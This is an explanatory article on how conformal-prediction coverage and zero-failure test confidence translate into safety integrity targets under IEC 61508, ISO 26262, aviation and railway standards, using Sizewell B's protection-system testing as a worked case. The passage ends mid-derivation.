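# Translating coverage and confidence levels into safety integrity targets

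## What coverage, confidence and safety integrity levels measure

Functional safety engineering deals with protective functions in machines, such as a controller that closes a gas valve when pressure rises, the trigger for an airbag, or an interlock that keeps a train off track occupied by another train. Published standards in the field state their targets as levels, probabilities of failure per use, or failure rates per hour. Machine learning researchers describe a model's reliability differently. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with almost any model, produces a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to include the right one in, for example, 99% of cases. Researchers also use ordinary sampling tests to put an upper bound on a model's error rate.

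A company that wants to use a trained model in a protective function therefore has to get from "wrong on at most one input in a thousand, with 95% confidence" to something like "fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours". Part of this is a change of units, but the rest is harder because the standards set numerical targets for the whole protective function, not just the model, and have many other requirements.

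### Coverage and confidence

In a hypothetical recycling plant, a camera films a conveyor belt from above, and a classifier gives each item a probability for each of four labels: battery, can, bottle and carton. The belt leads to a shredder, and a lithium battery in the shredder starts a fire.

The plant's engineers collect a calibration set of 99 labelled photographs that were not used in training. They score each photograph as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a higher score means the classifier did worse. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold. For every new item, the software then builds a prediction set by listing each label whose score is no higher than the threshold. The set may contain only "can" for a clean drinks can, and both "battery" and "can" for a crushed metal cylinder.

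Choosing the 90th score as the threshold determines how often the list contains the true label. If a new item comes from the same source as the 99 photographs, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is at or below the threshold, so the list includes the true label. The probability that a prediction set contains the true answer is called its coverage, written 1 − ε, where ε is the miss probability. Here coverage is at least 90% and ε is at most 10%. For n calibration examples, the threshold is the score whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The coverage guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, though its lists will be longer.

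That 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the plant might have collected. The 99 photographs it did collect may by chance include too many easy ones, which sets the threshold too low and makes the lists miss more than one item in ten. With 99 examples, this happens in nearly half of all draws. A guarantee about the plant's own calibration also needs a confidence level, written 1 − δ, which is the share of repeated calibrations or tests in which the stated bound would hold. "Coverage of at least 90% with 95% confidence" means that if the engineers repeated the calibration many times with fresh photographs, at least 95% of the resulting thresholds would deliver at least 90% coverage. They can get this guarantee by using the 95th score as the threshold instead of the 90th, which makes the lists longer. Statisticians call the average guarantee "marginal" and the guarantee for a particular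 calibration set "calibration-conditional".

Safety engineers often interpret confidence slightly differently. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes a 95% level as an assessment that there is a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property in question. Strictly, the 95% describes the procedure, and a probability for this particular piece of software would also require a prior assumption about how good such software tends to be. Under either interpretation, Ladkin's practical point holds that a statistical evaluation alone cannot meet a requirement that the software *shall* have a property, because it never provides certainty.

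Now suppose the plant's classifier gives each item a single label instead of a list. The engineers freeze the classifier, count its errors on fresh items and use the count to bound the frozen classifier's error rate. By a rule of thumb that Ladkin tabulates, 300 independent trials without an error support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and 460 such trials raise the confidence to 99%.

A bound of this sort applies to what the machine does, whereas coverage applies to a list of possible labels. The list "battery, can" counts as correct for a crushed battery but doesn't settle where the belt should send it. A system can even achieve perfect coverage by printing all four labels every time. Coverage becomes relevant to fires only once the plant adds a rule for acting on the list. If the belt diverts every item whose list includes "battery", and the diverter works, a battery can reach the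 shredder only when its list omits that label. If the belt instead follows the single most probable label, a battery can reach the shredder even when its list includes "battery".

### Levels, demands and rates per hour

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for protective functions, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. The current edition dates from 2010. Its basic unit is the safety function, meaning the whole chain from the sensor through the logic to the valve or brake. A demand is an occasion on which the function must act, and the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it fails to do so.

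At the recycling plant, only the batteries on the belt are demands, but coverage is measured over every item, including cartons. If one item in fifty is a battery, a system that misses every battery and gets everything else right has 98% coverage and a pfd of 1.

IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for functions that face a demand once a year or less. For functions in more frequent or continuous use, it sets the target as a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH), which is the average frequency of dangerous failures. The choice between them depends on how often the function has to act. An airbag controller runs whenever the car does, but it very rarely faces a demand. The plant's belt, with a battery every few minutes, would fall under PFH.

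Each band of pfd or PFH corresponds to a safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the most demanding. Engineers determine the level by comparing the risk without the safety function to the risk they can tolerate. For example, if pressure in a chemical vessel runs out of control once in ten years and the site can tolerate a rupture once in 20,000 years, the shut-off function may fail on at most one demand in 2,000. This is a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band.

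Carmakers use an adaptation of this standard, ISO 26262, which assigns levels differently. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales: severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how much of the time the car is in a situation where the event could do harm) from 1 to 4, and controllability (how hard it is for the driver to avert the harm) from 1 to 3. Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding them up: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Loss of braking on all wheels is rated ASIL D. The sum doesn't include failure rates, which ISO 26262 introduces later as hourly targets for random hardware faults that would defeat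 the safety goal.

Aviation regulators also start from severity. They sort an aircraft's possible failure conditions from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic" and set an average probability per flight hour for each class. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives figures of 10⁻⁷ for the aircraft and 10⁻⁹ for each key component. Early regulators took about one serious accident per million flight hours as their baseline and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gives 10⁻⁷. They then assumed about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, which leaves 10⁻⁹ for each. Strictly, then, the 10⁻⁹ figure applies to a failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, and several components may have to share it. Each severity class also has a design assurance level (DAL), from A for catastrophic down to E, which sets how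 rigorously the developers must work.

Railway engineers start from the hazard itself, such as a signal that shows clear when the track ahead is occupied. The tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest rate per hour at which that hazard may occur. Engineers divide this rate among the functions that could cause the hazard, and the band each function's share falls into determines its SIL. In recent editions of the railway standards, that share is called a tolerable functional failure rate, while older editions used THR for both the share and the total. The SIL table in the European signalling standard, EN 50129, has no per-demand column.

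| Scale | Level | Per demand | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, dangerous failures of a safety function | SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| ISO 26262, random hardware faults only | ASIL A | – | no target |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL B | – | below 10⁻⁷ (recommended) |
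| ISO 26262 | ASIL C | – | below 10⁻⁷ |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | – | below 10⁻⁸ |
| Aviation, one failure condition, per flight hour | DAL E, no safety effect | – | no target |
| Aviation | DAL D, minor | – | below 10⁻³ (for reference) |
| Aviation | DAL C, major | – | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Aviation | DAL B, hazardous | – | below 10⁻⁷ |
| Aviation | DAL A, catastrophic | – | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Railway, THR share of one function | SIL 1 | – | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
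| Railway | SIL 2 | – | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Railway | SIL 3 | – | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Railway | SIL 4 | – | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lines up the automotive, aviation and general levels by approximate hourly failure rate, which is fine as a first orientation. However, ISO 26262 contains no mapping from ASIL to SIL, and published comparisons put ASIL D level with DAL A, level with DAL B or somewhere between. ASIL D's hourly hardware failure rate would place it beside SIL 4, but trade publications usually pair it with SIL 3, so the levels clearly depend on something other than failure rate.

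### Random and systematic failures

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the definitions from ISO 26262. Random hardware errors occur unpredictably during the life of a part and follow a probability distribution. Systematic errors follow deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can remove them. A capacitor drying out after nine years is a random failure. If a program divides by zero whenever the vehicle speed is exactly zero, the error is systematic, because it will occur every time and in every copy sold. The standard addresses both kinds of error in hardware design but only systematic errors in software design.

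This is why much of each scale consists of instructions for developers. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, writes that hardware engineers measure random failures to judge a component, while software engineers meet a SIL by applying more rigorous techniques at higher levels. According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), whether a SIL corresponds to a numerical range depends on the standard, but once risk analysis has produced the level, engineers use it to set the rigour of the development process.

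Under IEC 61508, a function reaches its SIL only if its calculated probability of dangerous failure is low enough, its hardware has the minimum required redundancy, and its elements have sufficient systematic capability. Systematic capability is a grade for how carefully the developers specified, designed, reviewed and tested each element, and the function can rank no higher than its lowest-graded element. In a footnote to tables that match numbers of trials to SILs, Ladkin warns that the standard sets no explicit numerical requirement of this kind for software. Its numbers apply to random failures of safety functions, which always involve some hardware.

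Aviation separates software levels from failure rates even more strictly. DO-178C, the software standard, lists 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D, and at level A the tests must show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. DO-178C explicitly states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so safety analysts may not enter "level A" in a fault tree as 10⁻⁹.

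Not everyone accepts the distinction IEC 61508 makes, and Ladkin declines to endorse it. A software fault may be deterministic, but the inputs that trigger it occur by chance, so failures still occur at some rate. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, a 2020 paper, goes further and argues that machine learning might one day support better safety cases than conventional software has now, because developers of conventional software usually calculate no probability when they determine a SIL or ASIL. This argument has some merit, because anyone with enough representative data can measure how often a neural network errs, whereas code review and branch testing check the program that runs the network but reveal almost nothing about its millions of learned weights.

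For the measurement to be valid, Ladkin requires that inputs in future use follow exactly the same distribution as inputs in the record, and that observers have caught every failure. He recalls software whose developers had expressly tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured the assessors that it had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended, which no amount of operating history from places without jammers would have revealed.

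### Calling a classifier "SIL 3"

Suppose a developer runs a frozen classifier through 3,000 independent demands and sees no failures. By Ladkin's figures, this supports with 95% confidence a failure probability below 10⁻³, the upper edge of the SIL 3 band. A small team could easily run this test. Does this result justify calling the classifier SIL 3?

The figure holds, at best, for a function that acts once a year or less. If the function were in frequent use, the target would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, and Ladkin's figure would become 30 million hours without failure, about 3,400 years on a single machine. Even in the rare-demand case, the classifier takes up the whole failure allowance, which leaves none for hardware failures. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) analyses a toy system that sorts objects into "left" and "right", and splits the SIL 1 limit of 0.1 between hardware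 failures and the algorithm, 0.05 each. The same split at SIL 3 would leave the classifier 5 × 10⁻⁴ and double the test to 6,000 demands.

The number covers only one of the three counts, and the developer has offered nothing on the other two, systematic capability and redundancy. A classifier by itself also isn't a safety function. The draft of the next edition of IEC 61508 allows engineers to apply the standard to part of a safety function but provides no final SIL statement for a part, according to its scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI.

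The developer can claim only that, with 95% confidence, this frozen classifier fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands like those in the test. An engineer can use that bound in the calculation for a whole function. The label "SIL 3" implies much more, none of which the test supports.

Some engineers have tried to give learned components their own numerical target. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) borrows one from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety-related sensors, because a learned component, like a sensor, varies with its surroundings. The method derives the required probability of a correct measurement from the PFH limit and the rate at which the system calls on the function. For SIL 3 this probability is 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which makes the allowed miss probability tens of thousands of times smaller than the 10⁻³ in the example. Both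 readings of "SIL 3" are reasonable, but they require very different amounts of data, and a claim of SIL 3 alone doesn't show which one is meant.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* also describes a way around the problem, in which a simple conventional system with the necessary SIL checks every dangerous decision of the AI by simpler rules and blocks the dangerous reactions. The level then depends on the checker. This works only where a simple checker can detect the danger, and people tend to use neural networks for tasks that simple rules can't handle.

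### Standards for AI in safety functions, late 2026

Standards bodies have begun to write rules for learned components, but most of the work is unfinished. The rules for road vehicles are furthest along. ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it as an extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448; the latter deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from several sources, including a definition of the input space and shortcomings found in operation. In a case study of battery-charge estimation, *AI Safety Assurance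 in Electric Vehicles* (2025) notes that a pre-processing step without AI stays under ISO 26262 even when it belongs to an AI system. In February 2026, ISO (2026) registered proposals for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

For other industries, the main published document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a non-binding technical report that describes methods and risk factors. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements. Engineers will use it alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from DIN, the German standards body. TS 22440 is still in preparation. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, the worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and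 AI systems*.

The third edition of IEC 61508 depends on that work. Voting on the edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. The draft scope that BSI published sorts AI software into classes from TR 5469. Class I is software that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but known methods can fill the gap. No such set of methods exists for class III. The draft applies to class I outright and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. It mentions class III only once, in a note that allows the concept of a SIL for the *hardware* that runs software of any class, so a chip may have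 a SIL even though the network on it has none.

Judging by their published scopes and summaries, none of these documents contains a rule that converts an ε and a δ into a SIL or an ASIL. A statistical bound can serve as one piece of evidence in a wider safety argument, which is the kind of case ISO/PAS 8800 expects developers to make. The closest thing to a statistical route is Annex D in Part 7 of IEC 61508, which is older and unrelated to AI. It gives non-binding guidance on judging existing software by its operating history, provided that the software hasn't changed in the meantime. Ladkin examined the annex after a query from industry and found it too thin for non-experts to apply successfully. A developer who submitted a conformal guarantee to an assessor in December 2026 would therefore have to justify its use as evidence case by case.

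## How the two probabilities combine in a reactor protection system

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Suffolk, England, has two systems that can each shut down its reactor on their own. The primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software, according to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, and a much simpler hardwired system backs it up. A demand is an event, such as a broken coolant pipe, after which the primary system must shut the reactor down and keep it safe. The software contains no machine learning, but its assessors faced the same problem as anyone who holds a conformal or sampling bound today. They had a failure probability in which they were fairly confident, and they had to put a number into the safety calculation for the whole plant.

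*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a reactor protection system that was originally required to have a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence from the development process, testing and code analysis supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the wider plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because engineers could claim greater reliability for the backup. The regulators accepted the system on qualitative evidence.

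The utility also volunteered a statistical test, separate from the licensing. According to Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, a simulator would generate 5,000 demands representative of real ones, and the system had to handle all of them correctly. Bishop and colleagues report that the testing supported a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ at a high confidence level.

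They also recall an argument from the licensing discussions, which was roughly that since we are reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, we can claim only 10⁻³ and treat that as the true figure. Whether this is sound depends on how ε and δ combine.

### The zero-failure rule

A system with a pfd of exactly ε gets through one demand with probability 1 − ε. If the demands are independent, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and a worse system has a smaller chance. A zero-failure test of n demands therefore passes a system with a pfd of ε or worse with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To claim a pfd below ε with confidence 1 − δ, the tester needs an n large enough that

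(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε). For small ε, the bound is close to 3/ε at 95% confidence and 4.6/ε at 99%, which explains Ladkin's rule of thumb. At Sizewell B, ε was 10⁻³ and n was 5,000. Since 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.0067, 5,000 demands without a failure give 99.3% confidence. For 99% confidence, 4,603 would have been enough.

The same calculation gives the number of demands for the upper edge of each SIL band. If the test allows one failure, the tester must add the probability of exactly one failure, nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side. A second allowed failure adds another term.

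| Claim | 95%, no failures | 95%, one | 95%, two | 99%, no failures | 99%, one | 99%, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, pfd below 10⁻¹ | 29 | 46 | 61 | 44 | 64 | 81 |
| SIL 2, pfd below 10⁻² | 299 | 473 | 628 | 459 | 662 | 838 |
| SIL 3, pfd below 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 4,603 | 6,636 | 8,403 |
| SIL 4, pfd below 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 46,050 | 66,381 | 84,057 |

Each step up in SIL lowers the target pfd by a factor of ten and so requires ten times as much testing, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

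IEC 61508 doesn't settle which confidence column to use. Bishop and colleagues found nothing in it about the confidence a SIL requires. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) found several figures scattered through the first edition, including 70% for hardware failure data and examples at 95% and 99% for software with an operating history.

British practice has since moved to larger tests. For the newer EPR reactor, EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expected 50,000. EDF's 2017 plan for Hinkley Point C proposed 50,000, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If all 50,000 succeed, they support a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ or lower with 99.3% confidence. Littlewood seems to say that Sizewell B also had a test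 of about this size, but the other accounts give 5,000.

### After a failure

The columns for one and two failures have limited use at a nuclear plant, because no regulator would license software with a known fault. The engineers would have to fix the fault and work out how long to test the software again.

One suggestion was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test, but this ignores the earlier failure. Littlewood and Wright point out that a supplier who can retake the same test indefinitely will eventually pass, whatever the true pfd. They propose counting all demands, old and new, and requiring a total of 6,635 when there has been one failure (one fewer than in the table, because they use a Bayesian calculation). If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system must then handle 5,635 more without error. If it comes on demand 4,602, only 2,033 more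 are needed, which makes the second test easier than the first.

Littlewood and Wright prefer to require a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed, rather than a bound on the pfd. This target always makes the second test harder. The first test is still 4,602 demands long, but one failure raises the total to 9,229.

Both rules assume that the repair did no harm, and Littlewood and Wright admit that their model can't represent a repair that makes the software much worse. This matters more for neural networks because the usual repair is retraining, which can change every weight. A developer therefore has little reason to count the old version's failure-free demands toward the new one.

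### The conditions for a valid test

The zero-failure rule also depends on how the tests are run. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that IEC 61508 sets. The test demands must match those in service, and an adequate mechanism must detect any failure; both conditions resemble Ladkin's. The runs must also be independent with respect to the cause of failure, there must be more than 100 of them, and none may fail.

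A reactor protection system meets these conditions unusually well. It resets after each shutdown, so every run starts from the same state. The correct response to a simulated accident is also easy to determine, because the reactor should trip.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a much worse candidate. A client wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and produces logs of 100 million hours without failure. But an operating system's behaviour depends on what has happened since boot-up, so one independent run lasts until shutdown, and its input is the whole sequence of everything that arrived during the run. Such a sequence almost never occurs twice. Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone could show that future inputs will follow the same distribution.

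A frozen image classifier is more like the reactor system because its output depends only on the current image. However, neighbouring video frames aren't independent, and finding every failure requires correct labels for every test image.

Matching the distribution is hard for any system. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand. One class makes up 0.2% of expected demands, so it gets six tests. If the forecast is right, the 95% bound on the pfd is 10⁻³. If that class actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 4 × 10⁻², because six tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 39% within the class. Another 300 tests of the rare class would bring the bound down to 2.2 × 10⁻³, and 300 more for each of the five classes would restore it to 10⁻³. Extra tests can therefore protect against a poor forecast,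 but only for classes that the testers have identified.

### What 99% confidence means

If all of a supplier's systems had a pfd of 2 × 10⁻³, about one in 10,000 would pass a test of 4,603 demands by luck. Each system that passed would be falsely claimed to have a "pfd below 10⁻³, with 99% confidence". The test would still meet its requirement to pass no more than 1% of systems this bad.

In the frequentist reading, confidence is a property of the test procedure. The probability that a particular system meets its claim also depends on what sort of systems are submitted for testing, and the test results contain no information about that.

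A Bayesian analysis includes this information as a prior distribution over possible values of the pfd. Each clean demand shifts weight towards the lower values. Littlewood and Wright use a uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean demands, the probability that the pfd is below ε is then 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹. This is the frequentist formula with one extra demand, so the Bayesian analysis needs 4,602 clean demands instead of 4,603. Because the numbers are so close, it's easy to switch from the frequentist reading to the Bayesian one without noticing that the second depends on a prior.

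The uniform prior is a strange description of a reactor protection system because it implies that, before any testing, the system has a 50% chance of failing on more than half of all demands and only a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting its target. Most assessors would expect better from a competent supplier. But the uniform prior isn't always the cautious choice. Under it, the expected pfd keeps falling as the system handles more demands without a failure, whereas an assessor who knew about the supplier with the 2 × 10⁻³ systems would still expect a pfd of 2 × 10⁻³ after any number of them.

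The assumption lets the Bayesian assessor calculate the probability of failure on the next demand, which is the average of the pfd over all the values the assessor still considers possible. With a uniform prior and n demands without a failure, this probability is 1/(n + 2). After 5,000 such demands it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, a fifth of the Sizewell target.

### The chance of failure on the next demand

Without a prior, that figure can't be calculated. Littlewood and Wright expect that in practice people will treat 99% confidence in 10⁻³ as if the pfd were 10⁻³, and they call this "dangerously misleading". The analysis puts no limit on how high the pfd may be in the remaining 1% of cases.

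Bishop and colleagues work out the worst case. An assessor is willing to say only that, with confidence 1 − δ, the pfd is at most ε. Here confidence is a degree of belief. To make the average pfd as high as this statement allows, put the whole of the 1 − δ exactly at ε, and put the remaining δ at a pfd of 1, a system that always fails. The average is then

(1 − δ) × ε + δ × 1 = ε + δ − εδ.

For 99.3% confidence in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³, the combined pfd is 0.0077, or about one failure in 130 demands. Doubt about the claimed pfd contributes almost seven times as much to this total as the claimed pfd itself.

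The formula treats ε and δ alike, so the result can never be smaller than δ. At 99% confidence, the chance of failure on the next demand may be as high as 0.01 even if the claimed pfd is zero, so 99% confidence in any pfd can't by itself support a claim of 10⁻³ for the next demand. The reasoning from the Sizewell discussions would have required 99.91% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ to support that claim. For a target of 10⁻⁵, the assessor would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

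This worst case is too pessimistic once the system has passed any test, because a system that always fails can't pass one. Bishop and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for an assessor who starts with 99% confidence in a pfd below 5 × 10⁻⁴. Before any tests, the worst-case chance of failure is 0.0105. It falls to 0.0030 after one failure-free demand and to 0.00057 after 50. For an assessor who starts with only 90% confidence, it falls to 0.00089 after 100 failure-free demands. So the Sizewell reasoning doesn't hold on belief alone, but it can hold after a modest number of failure-free tests.

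The difficulty is justifying the initial 90%. At Sizewell B, the evidence could come from the development records and the extensive analysis of the code. The developers of a neural network have less evidence to offer, because they can learn so little from code review. Also, no number of clean tests will bring the worst case below the 5 × 10⁻⁴ that the assessor started with, unless the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults. That may be reasonable for a short program with a formal proof, but it would be hard to justify for an image classifier.

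### Sample sizes for a target of 10⁻³

Estimates of the number of failure-free demands needed to show a pfd of 10⁻³ differ by a factor of ten because they are answers to different questions.

| Question | Clean demands |
|---|---|
| Starting from a uniform prior, is the chance of failure on the next demand at most 10⁻³? | 998 |
| Would a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ or worse pass the test at most 5% of the time? | 2,995 |
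| Would it pass at most 1% of the time? | 4,603 |
| Is the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand, ε + δ − εδ, at most 10⁻³? | about 10,200 |

The first answer is an average, so the system could still miss the target. With the uniform prior, there is still a 37% probability after 998 clean demands that the pfd is above 10⁻³. The average meets the target only because much lower values offset the higher ones.

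The two middle answers suit someone who screens many systems and wants to limit how often a bad one passes. They need no prior, but they don't give a probability for the next demand.

The last answer comes from dividing the allowance of 10⁻³ between ε and δ. An even division requires about 15,200 demands. Assigning most of the allowance to ε is better, because the test length grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The best choice is close to δ = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 9 × 10⁻⁴, which requires about 10,200 demands. This answer needs no explicit prior, but it treats the test's 99.99% confidence as a degree of belief, which the frequentist calculation alone doesn't justify. It is also conservative, because it still allows for an impossible system that passes all 10,200 demands and then always fails.

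Conformal prediction produces the same gap. Suppose the engineers use the largest of n calibration scores as their threshold. A prediction set then misses the true answer only if that answer's score is higher than all n. With 999 calibration examples, the marginal miss probability is at most 1 in 1,000. A calibration-conditional guarantee of the same limit with 95% confidence requires 2,995 examples, by the zero-failure rule.

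### One number or two

A safety engineer who adds up the risks of a whole plant needs the chance that the protection system will fail when something goes wrong. This is the expected pfd, which has the advantage of including the doubt about how good the system is. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three were very sceptical. The other nine were about 90% confident that the function was in SIL 2 or better, but their judgements implied an average pfd of 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1, because they allowed a small chance that the function was very unreliable.

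Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, add a mathematical argument for using the single number. For a system with one unknown pfd, treating the expected value as the true one never overstates the chance of surviving a long period without failure. An extreme example shows the weakness of this approach. System A certainly has a pfd of 0.01, while system B has a 99% chance of being perfect and a 1% chance of failing every time, so its expected pfd is also 0.01. Over 1,000 demands, A has about one chance in 23,000 of avoiding failure, while B has a 99% chance. The single number is safe to use for B, but it leaves out nearly everything a buyer would want to know.

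The more uncertain system is the better one here, which is awkward for regulators. Strigini and Wright note that minimising risk can conflict with other things regulators value, such as predictability. It might also be easy to find out which version of B is present, since a single test would expose the bad one.

Using the single number can be dangerous with redundant systems. If a plant installs two copies of system B as parallel channels, the probability of failure is still 0.01, because the copies have the same design and if one always fails, so does the other. An engineer might instead multiply 0.01 by 0.01 and claim 10⁻⁴. Strigini and Wright list parallel systems among the cases where using the expected value isn't guaranteed to be cautious. Two learned components trained on the same data could also share their faults.

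Keeping ε and δ apart is also useful in practice, because the system may need a better design if ε is too high, whereas a high δ calls for more evidence. UK law expects risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and in the 1990s British government advisers suggested a separate principle that assessors should also be as confident as reasonably practicable. Bishop and colleagues wrote in 2011 that nobody had taken up the suggestion of formally demonstrating such confidence.

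*Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method for building safety arguments in which the confidence required depends on the claim and the decision. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) treat confidence as a subjective probability that a claim is true. They set the threshold by weighing confidence against the cost of increasing it, and they accept less evidence for functions at lower integrity levels. They quantify confidence last, after reviewers have checked the argument's logic and looked for reasons it might be wrong.

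They also give a formula for combining confidence with risk. The overall risk is the risk if the argument is right, times the probability that it is right, plus the risk if it is wrong, times the probability that it is wrong. If the first risk is ε and the second is certain failure, the formula gives the worst case of Bishop and colleagues. But the assessor may be able to defend a lower figure for the second risk, which reduces the confidence needed. For a claim of 10⁻⁴ to support a target of 10⁻³, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence if a wrong claim could mean certain failure, 99.1% if it could mean failure on at most one demand in ten, and 91% if the limit is one in a hundred.

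Some people question whether such calculations are worth making. Bloomfield and Rushby cite two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who argue that the calculations give a false sense of precision. They also cite a study in which practitioners doubted that a nuanced judgement could be reduced to a number. Bloomfield and Rushby's own earlier methods also had problems. These methods estimated confidence in *Assurance 2.0* arguments, which contain many linked claims, by multiplying the confidence in each claim or adding up the doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied them to an argument fragment with seven elements and found that 95% confidence overall required 99.3% in every element. It concluded that the figures are useful for comparing arguments but shouldn't be trusted as absolute values. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these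 methods for general use.

The criticism is weaker for a bound from a well-run test, where ε and δ come from counting, but it applies fully to the third figure, the risk if the claim is wrong. Neither a conformal guarantee nor a zero-failure test provides that figure, so the engineer has to get it from the rest of the design, such as a backup that would still work if the learned component failed every time.

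## Coverage after one calibration in a driver warning and a tissue classifier

At Sizewell B, the developers finished the software before anyone tested it. In conformal prediction, however, the examples used to establish the guarantee also set the system's threshold, so a different batch would have produced a slightly different system.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, defend the marginal guarantee, which averages over all such batches. They say it lets engineers use only about 30 examples to tune a driver warning to miss at most 5% of dangerous situations. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, warn that doctors who rely on the same kind of guarantee could trust a badly calibrated system.

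### Split conformal calibration

Both groups use split conformal prediction, the method from the recycling plant. Engineers calibrate a trained model on examples it wasn't trained on, sort the n calibration scores, and choose one as the threshold, leaving j examples above it. The system misses the true answer to a new input only if that answer scores above the threshold.

As before, a new example is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the joint ranking. Since j + 1 of those places are above the threshold, the marginal guarantee holds at ε if

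(j + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

This requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

The calibration-conditional guarantee limits the chance of an unlucky batch. Let c be the score that a share ε of all true answers exceed. If the engineers' threshold is below c, the system misses too much. That happens only when at most j of the n calibration examples score above c. Each one does so with probability ε, so if the examples are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of a bad calibration. The engineers can claim a miss rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ if

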